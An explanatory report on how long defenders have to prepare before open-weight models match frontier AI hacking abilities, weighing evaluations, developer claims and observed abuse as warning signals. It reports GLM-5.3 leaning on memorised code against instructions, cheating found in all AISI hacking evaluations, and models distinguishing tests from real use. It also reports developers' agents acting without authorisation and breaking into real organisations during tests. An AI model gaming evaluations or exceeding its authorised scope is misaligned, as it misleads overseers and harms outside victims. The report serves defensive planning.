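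For defenders, the hacking results matter more than whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's rules. If Moonshot did use Fable, it still hadn't matched the leading American models at hacking five weeks later. If it didn't, releasing Fable later would not have delayed Kimi K3.

### Eleven days from hosted model to open weights

A single developer can also provide both the hosted model and the open weights, in which case no other developer has to catch up. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page had a countdown to that date. Moonshot released the weights on the 27th, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* and Lv (2026) reported the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

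A defender who first learned of a capability from the hosted Kimi K3 therefore had eleven days before anyone could download a copy. The hospital group that needs five months would have finished more than four months late. Defenders who had already seen a closed model do the same things had more time, and most of what Kimi K3 could do was not new. Defenders had less time against attackers willing to use the hosted version, since its safeguards didn't stop them from trying. Attackers who wanted their own copy but couldn't get 64 specialised chips had to wait longer.

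Besides releasing the weights, Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day") a report on how it had trained the model, along with some of the software it had used. Moonshot claims that its methods get about 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computing. If the methods work as well for other developers, they may build an equivalent model sooner, even without distillation.

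Commey's model can be used to estimate who gains from such a release. At its baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of ordinary defenders would still have no substitute after a year if the weights stayed private, so publishing them at once adds slightly more access for defenders. If adversaries find substitutes slowly (0.2 a year) and defenders find them quickly (1.5 a year), publishing adds almost four times as much access for adversaries as for defenders. In both cases, unskilled attackers with no other route to the capability gain the most.

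These figures assume that people can use the weights as soon as they have them. When Commey allows for delays, defenders must put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries for immediate release with safeguards to do better than giving selected defenders a head start. Defenders had little time to find out what Kimi K3 could do, because AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

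## Published evaluations as the start: proof, credibility and delay

In the week between Kimi K3's release and its first official test results, a hospital's security manager could know that the model existed but had little reason to spend money in response, because developers describe almost every new model as better than the last. To justify replacing a server or cancelling appointments, the manager needs a specific claim, such as that the model can take over a small company's network unaided, and it has to come from someone the hospital believes. A published evaluation can provide a specific claim from a trusted source, which is the argument for starting the usable window on the day it comes out.

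### What an evaluation measures

Testers evaluate a capability by giving a model tasks with checkable answers and counting how often it succeeds within a fixed budget. AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in to read it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete exercises that hard.

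Some tests give credit for partial success. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a description of each of 41 Chrome flaws, and its score depends on how many of 16 steps towards full control it completes. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control through any of the flaws, so a reader who saw only the 32% could overestimate what an attacker would get from it.

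### Why defenders discount a developer's own claim

A developer that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising it. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos Preview as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The security firm Airbus Protect (2026) objected that outsiders couldn't separate the model's own reasoning from experts' guidance without independent audits of the prompts and inputs.

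How much a report of a capability should change a defender's estimate depends on who makes it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into networks like its own. The developer would announce this ability 90% of the time if the model had it, and 45% of the time if it didn't, because the announcement helps sales either way. The announcement should then raise the hospital's estimate from 30% to 46%. An independent tester might also report the ability 90% of the time when it is real, but only 5% of the time when it isn't. The tester's report alone should raise the estimate from 30% to 89%. If closing operating theatres makes sense only above 60%, the hospital should act on the tester's report but not on the developer's announcement.

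AISI is closer to the second kind of source. It sells no models, and it has run hacking tests on many developers' models since 2023, so it can compare a new model with older ones. But its independence is limited because it relied on Anthropic for early access to Mythos Preview, and a developer that disliked AISI's results could refuse access next time.

### Epoch AI's check on Anthropic

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and developing exploits for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, examined the public evidence for both skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

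Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain, but newer and harder benchmarks also showed large differences between them. Epoch AI took some of the scores from developers' own publications, so its check on Anthropic wasn't completely independent.

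The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more flaws partly because they were searching much harder.

The software library curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better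 judging which flaws were serious.

Epoch AI also found a reason informed people had disagreed. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

If the main advance is in turning known flaws into attacks, a software vendor needs its customers to install fixes sooner after it learns of a flaw. But a vendor that waited for Epoch AI to confirm that advance had to wait 65 days after Anthropic's announcement.

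### When rivals suspect each other

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines why good evidence may fail to persuade a competitor. The model has two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage.

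The model has two main results. The first is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which each lab is so afraid of losing its place in the race that it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The second is that selective disclosure, where a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. A warning is most credible when the rival that receives it is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

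If a rival can verify the evidence only by building a similar model, then by the time it believes the warning it has nearly caught up, and little of the lag remains. Independent testers can avoid this problem because they can check a model without building one. A hospital is even less able than a rival lab to verify a claim, and it too has to ask what the sender gains from alarming it, although it isn't racing Anthropic and so doesn't face the rival's problem directly.

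### How long results take

The table gives the delay between a model becoming available and an outside tester publishing results. For Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, the delay starts at the announcement. Testers rarely give the dates of their tests.

| Model | Tester | Available | Tested | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | METR | 6 Nov 2025 | Not stated | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 days |
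| Gemini 3 Pro | METR | 18 Nov 2025 | Not stated | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 days |
| Mythos Preview, early version | AISI | 7 Apr 2026 | Not stated | By 20 Apr 2026 | 13 days at most |
| Mythos Preview, early version | METR | 7 Apr 2026 | March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |
| Mythos Preview, April version | AISI | 7 Apr 2026 | Not stated | 13 May 2026 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | April 2026 | Not stated | 17 July 2026 | 78 to 107 days |
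| GLM-5.2 | AISI | June 2026 | Not stated | 17 July 2026 | 17 to 46 days |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | By 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | 3 Sept 2026 | Not stated | 1 Dec 2026 | 89 days |

A defender who waited for the published result would have lost between about a tenth and three-quarters of a four-month lag for the closed models in the table. Developers can be just as slow to publish their own results. OpenAI took nearly three months to release the system card for GPT-4o.

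METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains part of the delay. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It first sets up access to the model and adjusts the surrounding software on a small set of tasks. Then it runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs repair. Reviewers also check suspicious successes by hand, in case the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

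METR doesn't have the staff to test every model. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR publishes a result only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. It tested Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May, at least 38 days later.

Early access can remove most of the delay. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release on 7 August 2025, and METR's log lists the result under 6 August. Testers can also finish sooner by running fewer tests. UK AISI and CAISI published on Kimi K3 within a week, but they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than the other models' scores.

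### GLM-5.2 and the window that had already closed

AISI's July comparison of open and closed models came too late to give defenders advance warning of one of the capabilities it measured. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Attackers could therefore have Opus 4.6's level of skill on these tasks, without its safeguards, from the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. AISI published the comparison on 17 July, so a defender who first learned of that level of skill from AISI had a usable window of between −17 and −46 days.

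AISI concluded that defenders had a short time to prepare before attackers could get "today's frontier cyber capabilities" without the same safeguards. In July that meant the abilities of models like Mythos Preview, and defenders may still have had time to prepare for those. But attackers could already get what Opus 4.6 could do on the narrow tasks without those safeguards.

Faster testing would have helped only a little. Nobody can show that an open model has caught up until that model exists, so studies that measure a lag this way normally come out after the lag has ended. Even a result published on release day would have given defenders no advance warning. Testers can give some warning if the developer lets people use the model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but that gained defenders only four days.

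Estimates of the trend can also be out of date by the time they are published. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. By the time it published the February figure in May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend too.

### From a test network to a hospital

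Even a result published promptly can mislead, because a test network differs from a real one, such as a hospital's. The test network "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say for sure in April whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI has since built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy is still a simulation, but a defender who ignored the April result because the test was too easy had a much weaker reason to do so less than eight months later.

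Failures are also hard for defenders to interpret. In its first test, Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way. The warning proved justified about a month later, in May, when a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

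Token budgets affect the results too. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more might get further. Since AISI's scores for open models are probably slightly too low, a defender who relies on them may think attackers are further behind than they are.

When models pass nearly every test in a set, the tests are saturated and can only put a lower limit on the models' ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrow tasks, even with a small budget. With a larger budget, AISI could not have calculated the length of task the models could manage. METR has the same difficulty. On the day it added Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that its measurements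 above 16 hours are unreliable.

Some errors make a model look better than it is. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws that its researchers had inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can find an inserted flaw by spotting what has changed, but it can't find a flaw that has always been there in this way. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular prohibited it from doing so. AISI found some kind of cheating in all its own evaluations of hacking ability.

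Even an accurate and timely result may not tell defenders what to fix. Google could use the ExploitBench results directly because they concern its own browser. But reading about a 32-step attack on an imaginary company doesn't tell a hospital which of its machines to replace, or a bank whether its payment system is at risk. In April, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. This advice is sensible and much of it is inexpensive to follow, but a hospital would have received the same advice before Mythos Preview existed. The result gives the hospital a reason to hurry but no new instructions. The hospital would still have to test a copy of its own network to find out what to fix first.

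### Results on closed models as warnings about open ones

If open models follow closed ones by several months, a test of a closed model gives defenders early warning about later open models, so they don't have to wait for a study of those models. The record since early 2026 mostly supports this.

By 23 March, AISI had published results for closed models up to Opus 4.6 on its simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, came out in June, at least ten weeks later. By 20 April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack. The first open-weight model known to have done so was Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July. Defenders who acted on the April result had at least 98 days before anyone could download a model that could sometimes do the same.

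GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security says that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. Barry similarly found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

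These warnings don't include a date for the open equivalent, so defenders have to estimate it from past lags. AISI warned that these lags may be a poor guide after the jump in April. The lag also differs between tasks, as it did for Kimi K3. And 98 days is not enough for a hospital that needs five months, even if it starts the day the result comes out.

A warning of this kind is also less useful the longer it takes to test the closed model. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability four to seven months after its release, they will do so between early January and early April 2027. A defender who first learned what Astra could do from the Zero Energy result on 1 December would then have between 33 and 123 days to prepare. A result on release day would have given the defender the full four to seven months.

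## First observed abuse as the start: detection, attribution and reporting

Defenders can learn things from an attack on a real organisation that they may not learn from a test network. The victim had ordinary staff and whatever defences it could afford, and a criminal or a spy thought the attack was worth the effort. A hospital that can't tell from a simulation which of its servers to replace may be able to tell from an attack on another hospital. Some managers will also approve the spending only after a similar organisation has been attacked. A defender might therefore choose to start work when abuse is first observed.

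### The case for waiting

Predictions of misuse have often been wrong, or at least early. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. When it later published the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People did later use language models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites, traced to a French advertising agency, that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. But the agency set up its sites more than six years after OpenAI's warning, and most of the articles drew little response from real readers. A newspaper that spent heavily on defences in 2019 would have done so too soon, and perhaps for the wrong problem.

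Precautions can also restrict people's freedom. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give two examples from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software, arguing that the software would help criminals communicate in secret, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later government decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

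Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. If a government blocks the release of a model, for example, it burdens the developer and its honest customers to prevent crimes that someone else might commit.

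Reports of real incidents also show which defences matter. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how one person or a small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. The attackers got in where the owners had left a login page open to the internet with a weak password and no second check, and they usually gave up on networks with better protection. Amazon saw no sign that they had exploited any flaw in the firewalls, although a defender who had followed the news about AI might have expected them to use newly discovered software flaws. A few inexpensive measures would have kept these attackers out.

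A single incident can also mislead, because it shows only what one attacker did. Anthropic's 2026 report includes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and stronger passwords wouldn't fix those flaws.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, and they think tests before release could give defenders more time. Like Toner, they see restrictions as a way to gain time, a few months at most, and they want governments to use it to make society more *resilient*, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They suggest using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying outside experts to report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, also makes reducing uncertainty about AI's risks a policy goal.

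All of these resilience measures would help even if no attacker ever used AI, so work on them can start before anyone sees an AI-assisted attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record of funding such work. A government that won't pay for resilience until there is a victim is waiting for abuse, even though by their argument it has no reason to wait.

### The evidence dilemma

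Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Tests before release can't fully resolve this, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability.

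David Collingridge described a more general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse.

His dilemma applies most directly to decisions about AI models themselves, such as whether to publish the weights, since nobody can undo publication. It applies less directly to a hospital's defences, because replacing an old server doesn't become much harder once criminals have obtained a new model. But the hospital suffers whatever damage they do before it replaces the server.

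A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a precaution costs C and the threat is real with probability q. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the threat isn't real, but if it is, defenders lose an amount L before their protection is ready and then have to pay C anyway. Waiting is cheaper on average if q × (L + C) is less than C, which is the same as:

**L < C × (1 − q)/q**

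If the precaution costs $1 million and there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, waiting is cheaper when L is below $4 million.

L covers all the damage from the first attack until the protection works, so every delay increases it. Suppose attacks cost a group of hospitals $100,000 a week. If the hospitals learn of the attacks after eight weeks and then need 22 weeks to prepare, they lose $3 million, and waiting is slightly better than acting at once. If they learn of the attacks after 20 weeks, they lose $4.2 million and should have acted at once.

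The calculation assumes that the precaution works completely and that the same people bear both costs. In practice, a hospital that isn't among the early victims learns from other hospitals' losses. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait, even if hospitals as a group would lose less by preparing early.

### Five steps from an attack to a warning

Five things have to happen before most defenders can learn from an abuse: someone abuses the model, someone notices, someone works out that AI played a part, someone tells the victims or the authorities, and someone tells the public. People may use "first observed abuse" to mean any of the last four.

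What defenders learn first can depend on who detects the abuse. A company that catches misuse of its own model knows from the start that AI played a part, but may have to work out who the victims are. A victim knows about the break-in first and may never learn that AI was used.

The table covers an espionage campaign from 2025 and two of the earliest well-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

| Case | Attack began | Noticed | Victims or authorities told | Made public | Days from start to publicity |
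|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Not stated | Mid-September 2025 | Within about 10 days of detection | 13 Nov 2025 | Unknown, but about 59 from detection |
| Mexican agencies | December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 24 Feb 2026 | 55 to 85 |
| FortiGate firewalls | 11 Jan 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 18 to 22 Feb 2026 | 38 to 42 |

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic gives no start date, but its full report says that sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the campaign was already under way by then.

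Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported the Mexican case. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Accounts of the timing differ. Claims Journal says the activity lasted about a month from December, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) says it continued until mid-February. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) puts the start in late December, which would mean the case became public about two months after it began.

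Amazon's dates for the firewall campaign are more precise, because it recorded when it first and last saw the attackers' machines in use. The last sighting was on 18 February. Claims Journal wrote on 25 February that Amazon had reported the campaign the week before, so Amazon published within about four days of the last sighting but more than five weeks after the first.

Incident databases can hide these delays. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is dated 25 February, although its text says the thefts began in December. Like the catalogue dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied, the entry's date is about two months or more after the abuse began.

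### How investigators found out

Investigators uncovered both of the 2026 attacks because the attackers were careless. The group behind the firewall campaign left its plans and its victims' details on a publicly accessible server. Gambit was testing new ways to observe hackers when it found publicly available evidence of the Mexican attack, including the attacker's long conversations with Claude. A more careful attacker would not have left such evidence, so careless attackers are probably over-represented among the known cases.

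Without those files, investigators might not have realised how much of the work AI had done. The firewall attackers relied on common security tools that legitimate testers also use. AWS says the amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. Amazon concluded that AI had written it from oddities in the code and the AI-generated plans stored alongside it. A victim with only its own records might have blamed a large criminal group.

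Reports of an attack and of AI's role in it can also come out separately. In July 2026, Microsoft described some of the techniques used in an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. Anthropic, which could see Claude's part in it, published its own account on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). That was 41 to 71 days after Microsoft's report.

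Each AI company sees only the use of its own models. When Claude couldn't help, the attacker in Mexico turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT provided useful advice, while OpenAI says its tools refused. Either way, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have seen the whole attack from its own records. Stolen accounts also make detection harder. Anthropic describes an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

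### Who hears, and whether they believe it

Anthropic notified affected organisations during the ten days after it detected GTG-1002. Even ten days may be too late for a victim to prevent the theft, but the victim can still shut the attackers out. Other organisations, which could use news of the attack to prepare for the next one, waited about 59 days to learn of it.

Defenders may not believe a warning when it arrives. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because it contained no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own records. A sceptical security manager might reasonably not count 13 November as the date they learned of the capability.

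The Mexican case left more evidence, but some of the alleged victims disputed that they had been breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it hadn't identified any breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published its findings as it launched publicly with $61 million in funding. Its technical report followed on 10 April, 45 days after its first post. A defender who waited for that report learned of the attack at least 100 days after it began.

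Abuse of a hosted model can still warn defenders about the open-weight equivalent to come. In the invented hospital case, a criminal group began misusing the hosted model in month 5, and the open-weight model arrived in month 10. If the developer noticed the misuse at once and took as long to publish as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, the hospital group would hear at about the start of month 7, three months before the open-weight model arrived. That is much better than learning from the first open-weight attack in month 13, but the hospital group needs five months to prepare. If the developer told the hospital group within ten days, it would have more than four and a half months.

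### Why the first observed case is rarely the first

Anthropic believes GTG-1002 was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Whether it was first depends on what counts as substantial, because Anthropic had identified an earlier series of break-ins in June 2025, in which people directed Claude more closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, had already described a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

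The publicised cases are also a small part of the total. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, or more than 60 a month. This isn't a count of attacks, since one group may use many accounts and some accounts may have achieved nothing. But Anthropic says it chooses cases for its threat reports because they are notable or novel, so the reports leave out most of the misuse it detects, and the amount it doesn't detect is unknown.

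Suppose each attack has the same small chance, p, that somebody notices it and eventually makes it public. The chance that the first attack made public is also the first attack is then only p. On average, (1 − p)/p attacks come before the first one made public, or 19 if p is 5%. If attackers strike four times a month, the first attack comes after about a week on average, but the first one that will become public comes after five months. If investigation and reporting take two more months, that attack becomes public after seven months, which is the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability.

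These figures are invented, and a growing number of attacks would shorten the wait. p is likely to be lower for attackers who use open-weight models. No provider watches a model running on a private machine, so investigators have to rely on victims' records, informants or the attackers' mistakes. At the same rate of attack, a p of 1% gives an average wait of 25 months.

A provider can do little to stop a system that no longer depends on its model. Anthropic found a consultant using Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it from operating. Anthropic discovered the project only because the consultant had used Claude, rather than an open-weight model, to build it.

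Observed abuse can also lag well behind the most capable models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted up to August. All the malicious cyber activity in it involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none involving its more capable Mythos-class models or Fable. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a vendor waiting for a confirmed criminal attack with one of these more capable models would still have had no reason to start work. Restricted access and safeguards may explain why Anthropic found no such activity, but neither would apply to an equally capable open-weight model.

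### When a developer's own agents cause the incident

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' own agents acted without authorisation. These cases show how long such incidents can take to become public, even when the model belongs to a company with a team of safety researchers. They aren't evidence of how quickly criminals adopt a capability, because no criminal chose the targets.

| Incident | Date | What happened next | Days between |
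|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Confirmation came around 19 September | About 111 to 141 |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | 5 from the first day |
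| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 from the first day |

The intervals end at different steps, so they can't be used to rank the companies by speed. They also combine the time a developer took to notice an incident with the time it took to tell anyone. A company that found an incident after 80 days and reported it four days later would have the same interval as one that noticed on the first day and waited 84 days to report it.

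In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, and the public waited much longer to learn of it, until Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but one would expect this difference, because a victim has an urgent reason to investigate a break-in, while a developer may not know that a test has affected anyone outside the company.

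Delays this long matter because the incidents were evidence of a capability. A defender who learned on 30 July, rather than in April, that a model could break into a real organisation during a test lost 91 to 120 days of preparation, at least three-quarters of a four-month lag. California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is much shorter than these delays, but many incidents fall outside the legal definition.

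### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Waiting for the first case makes most sense when the harm is small and happens often. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese studio running a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to impersonate people. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Suppose a similar scheme reached 12,500 new people a week for a year and the public heard about it after eight weeks. It would already have reached 100,000 people, but the warning could still help the next 550,000. If half of them recognised the deception, the warning would protect 275,000 people.

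Early victims can help later ones only if they realise what has happened. Users of the dating apps couldn't tell the AI personas from the real people the studio had mixed in with them. Even when people report a fraud, it can be hard to tell how common it is. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited. A bank can therefore know that criminals use AI to imitate customers, but not whether they do it often enough to justify changing how it confirms payments.

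Elections are harder to protect this way because a warning has to come before election day. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Russian state media using Claude to produce false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 vote. The report came out nearly a year after that vote. It also describes an operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 general election, so Kenyans have time to act on the warning.

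With a biological attack, the first unmistakable observation may be the disaster itself. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) contrasts this with cyberattacks, which are common and fairly predictable, and which companies and governments have established ways to share information about. Biological misuse is rare, and AI companies and governments have no settled channel for sharing information about it. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds that a company could break export-control laws by sharing findings related to weapons, which makes keeping quiet legally safer.

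The evidence investigators can see before an attack is usually ambiguous. In May 2026, an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The research, planned at a military institute, could have contributed to a vaccine or made the virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and informed the authorities that month, but the operator regained access within days. The public learned of the case on 10 September, 102 to 132 days after the filter blocked the request.

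Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended any harm, and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of adversary countries and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed their work was basic science or defensive.

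The earlier calculation shows how much the size of the first loss matters. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, acting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of the catastrophe exceeds about 1%. Better screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan want to start now, might be such a precaution. If blocking useful research raised the precaution's total cost to $20 billion, the chance would have to exceed about 17%. So people who agree that nobody should wait for a biological attack can still disagree about which precautions to take, because they differ over what each one would cost and how likely the attack is.

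Hersman proposes a permanent centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies could share classified evidence of such threats, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Officials there could learn of a suspicious request before anyone acted on it. Hospitals would probably hear much later and in less detail, if at all, because a warning that named the pathogen might also help someone trying to use it.

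## Claude Mythos Preview: who learned when, and how much of the lag was left

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. Anthropic published the date its staff began using the model and named the first partners to receive it. It never offered the model to the general public, so different groups of defenders learned of the capability, and got to use it, at different times. In November 2026, people still disagreed about when attackers could first use an equivalent.

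### From internal use to open weights

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| March | Launch partners start using the model, and news of it leaks | 5 to 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and publishes the system card | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 19 May | IBM joins Project Glasswing | 84 |
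| 2 June | About 150 more organisations get access | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 112 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights | 153 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 185 |
| 9 November | Wired reports that an open model is close to the best closed one | 258 |

Counting from 24 February is slightly arbitrary, because the model must have gained some of its ability earlier, during training. The full capability may also have appeared some weeks later, since the early version seems to have been only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

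Anthropic chose a restricted release because of its own test results, so it must have known of the hacking ability before the first partners started using the model. In its launch announcement, which Mosk quotes, Anthropic said that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". If that means at least three weeks, they had started by 17 March.

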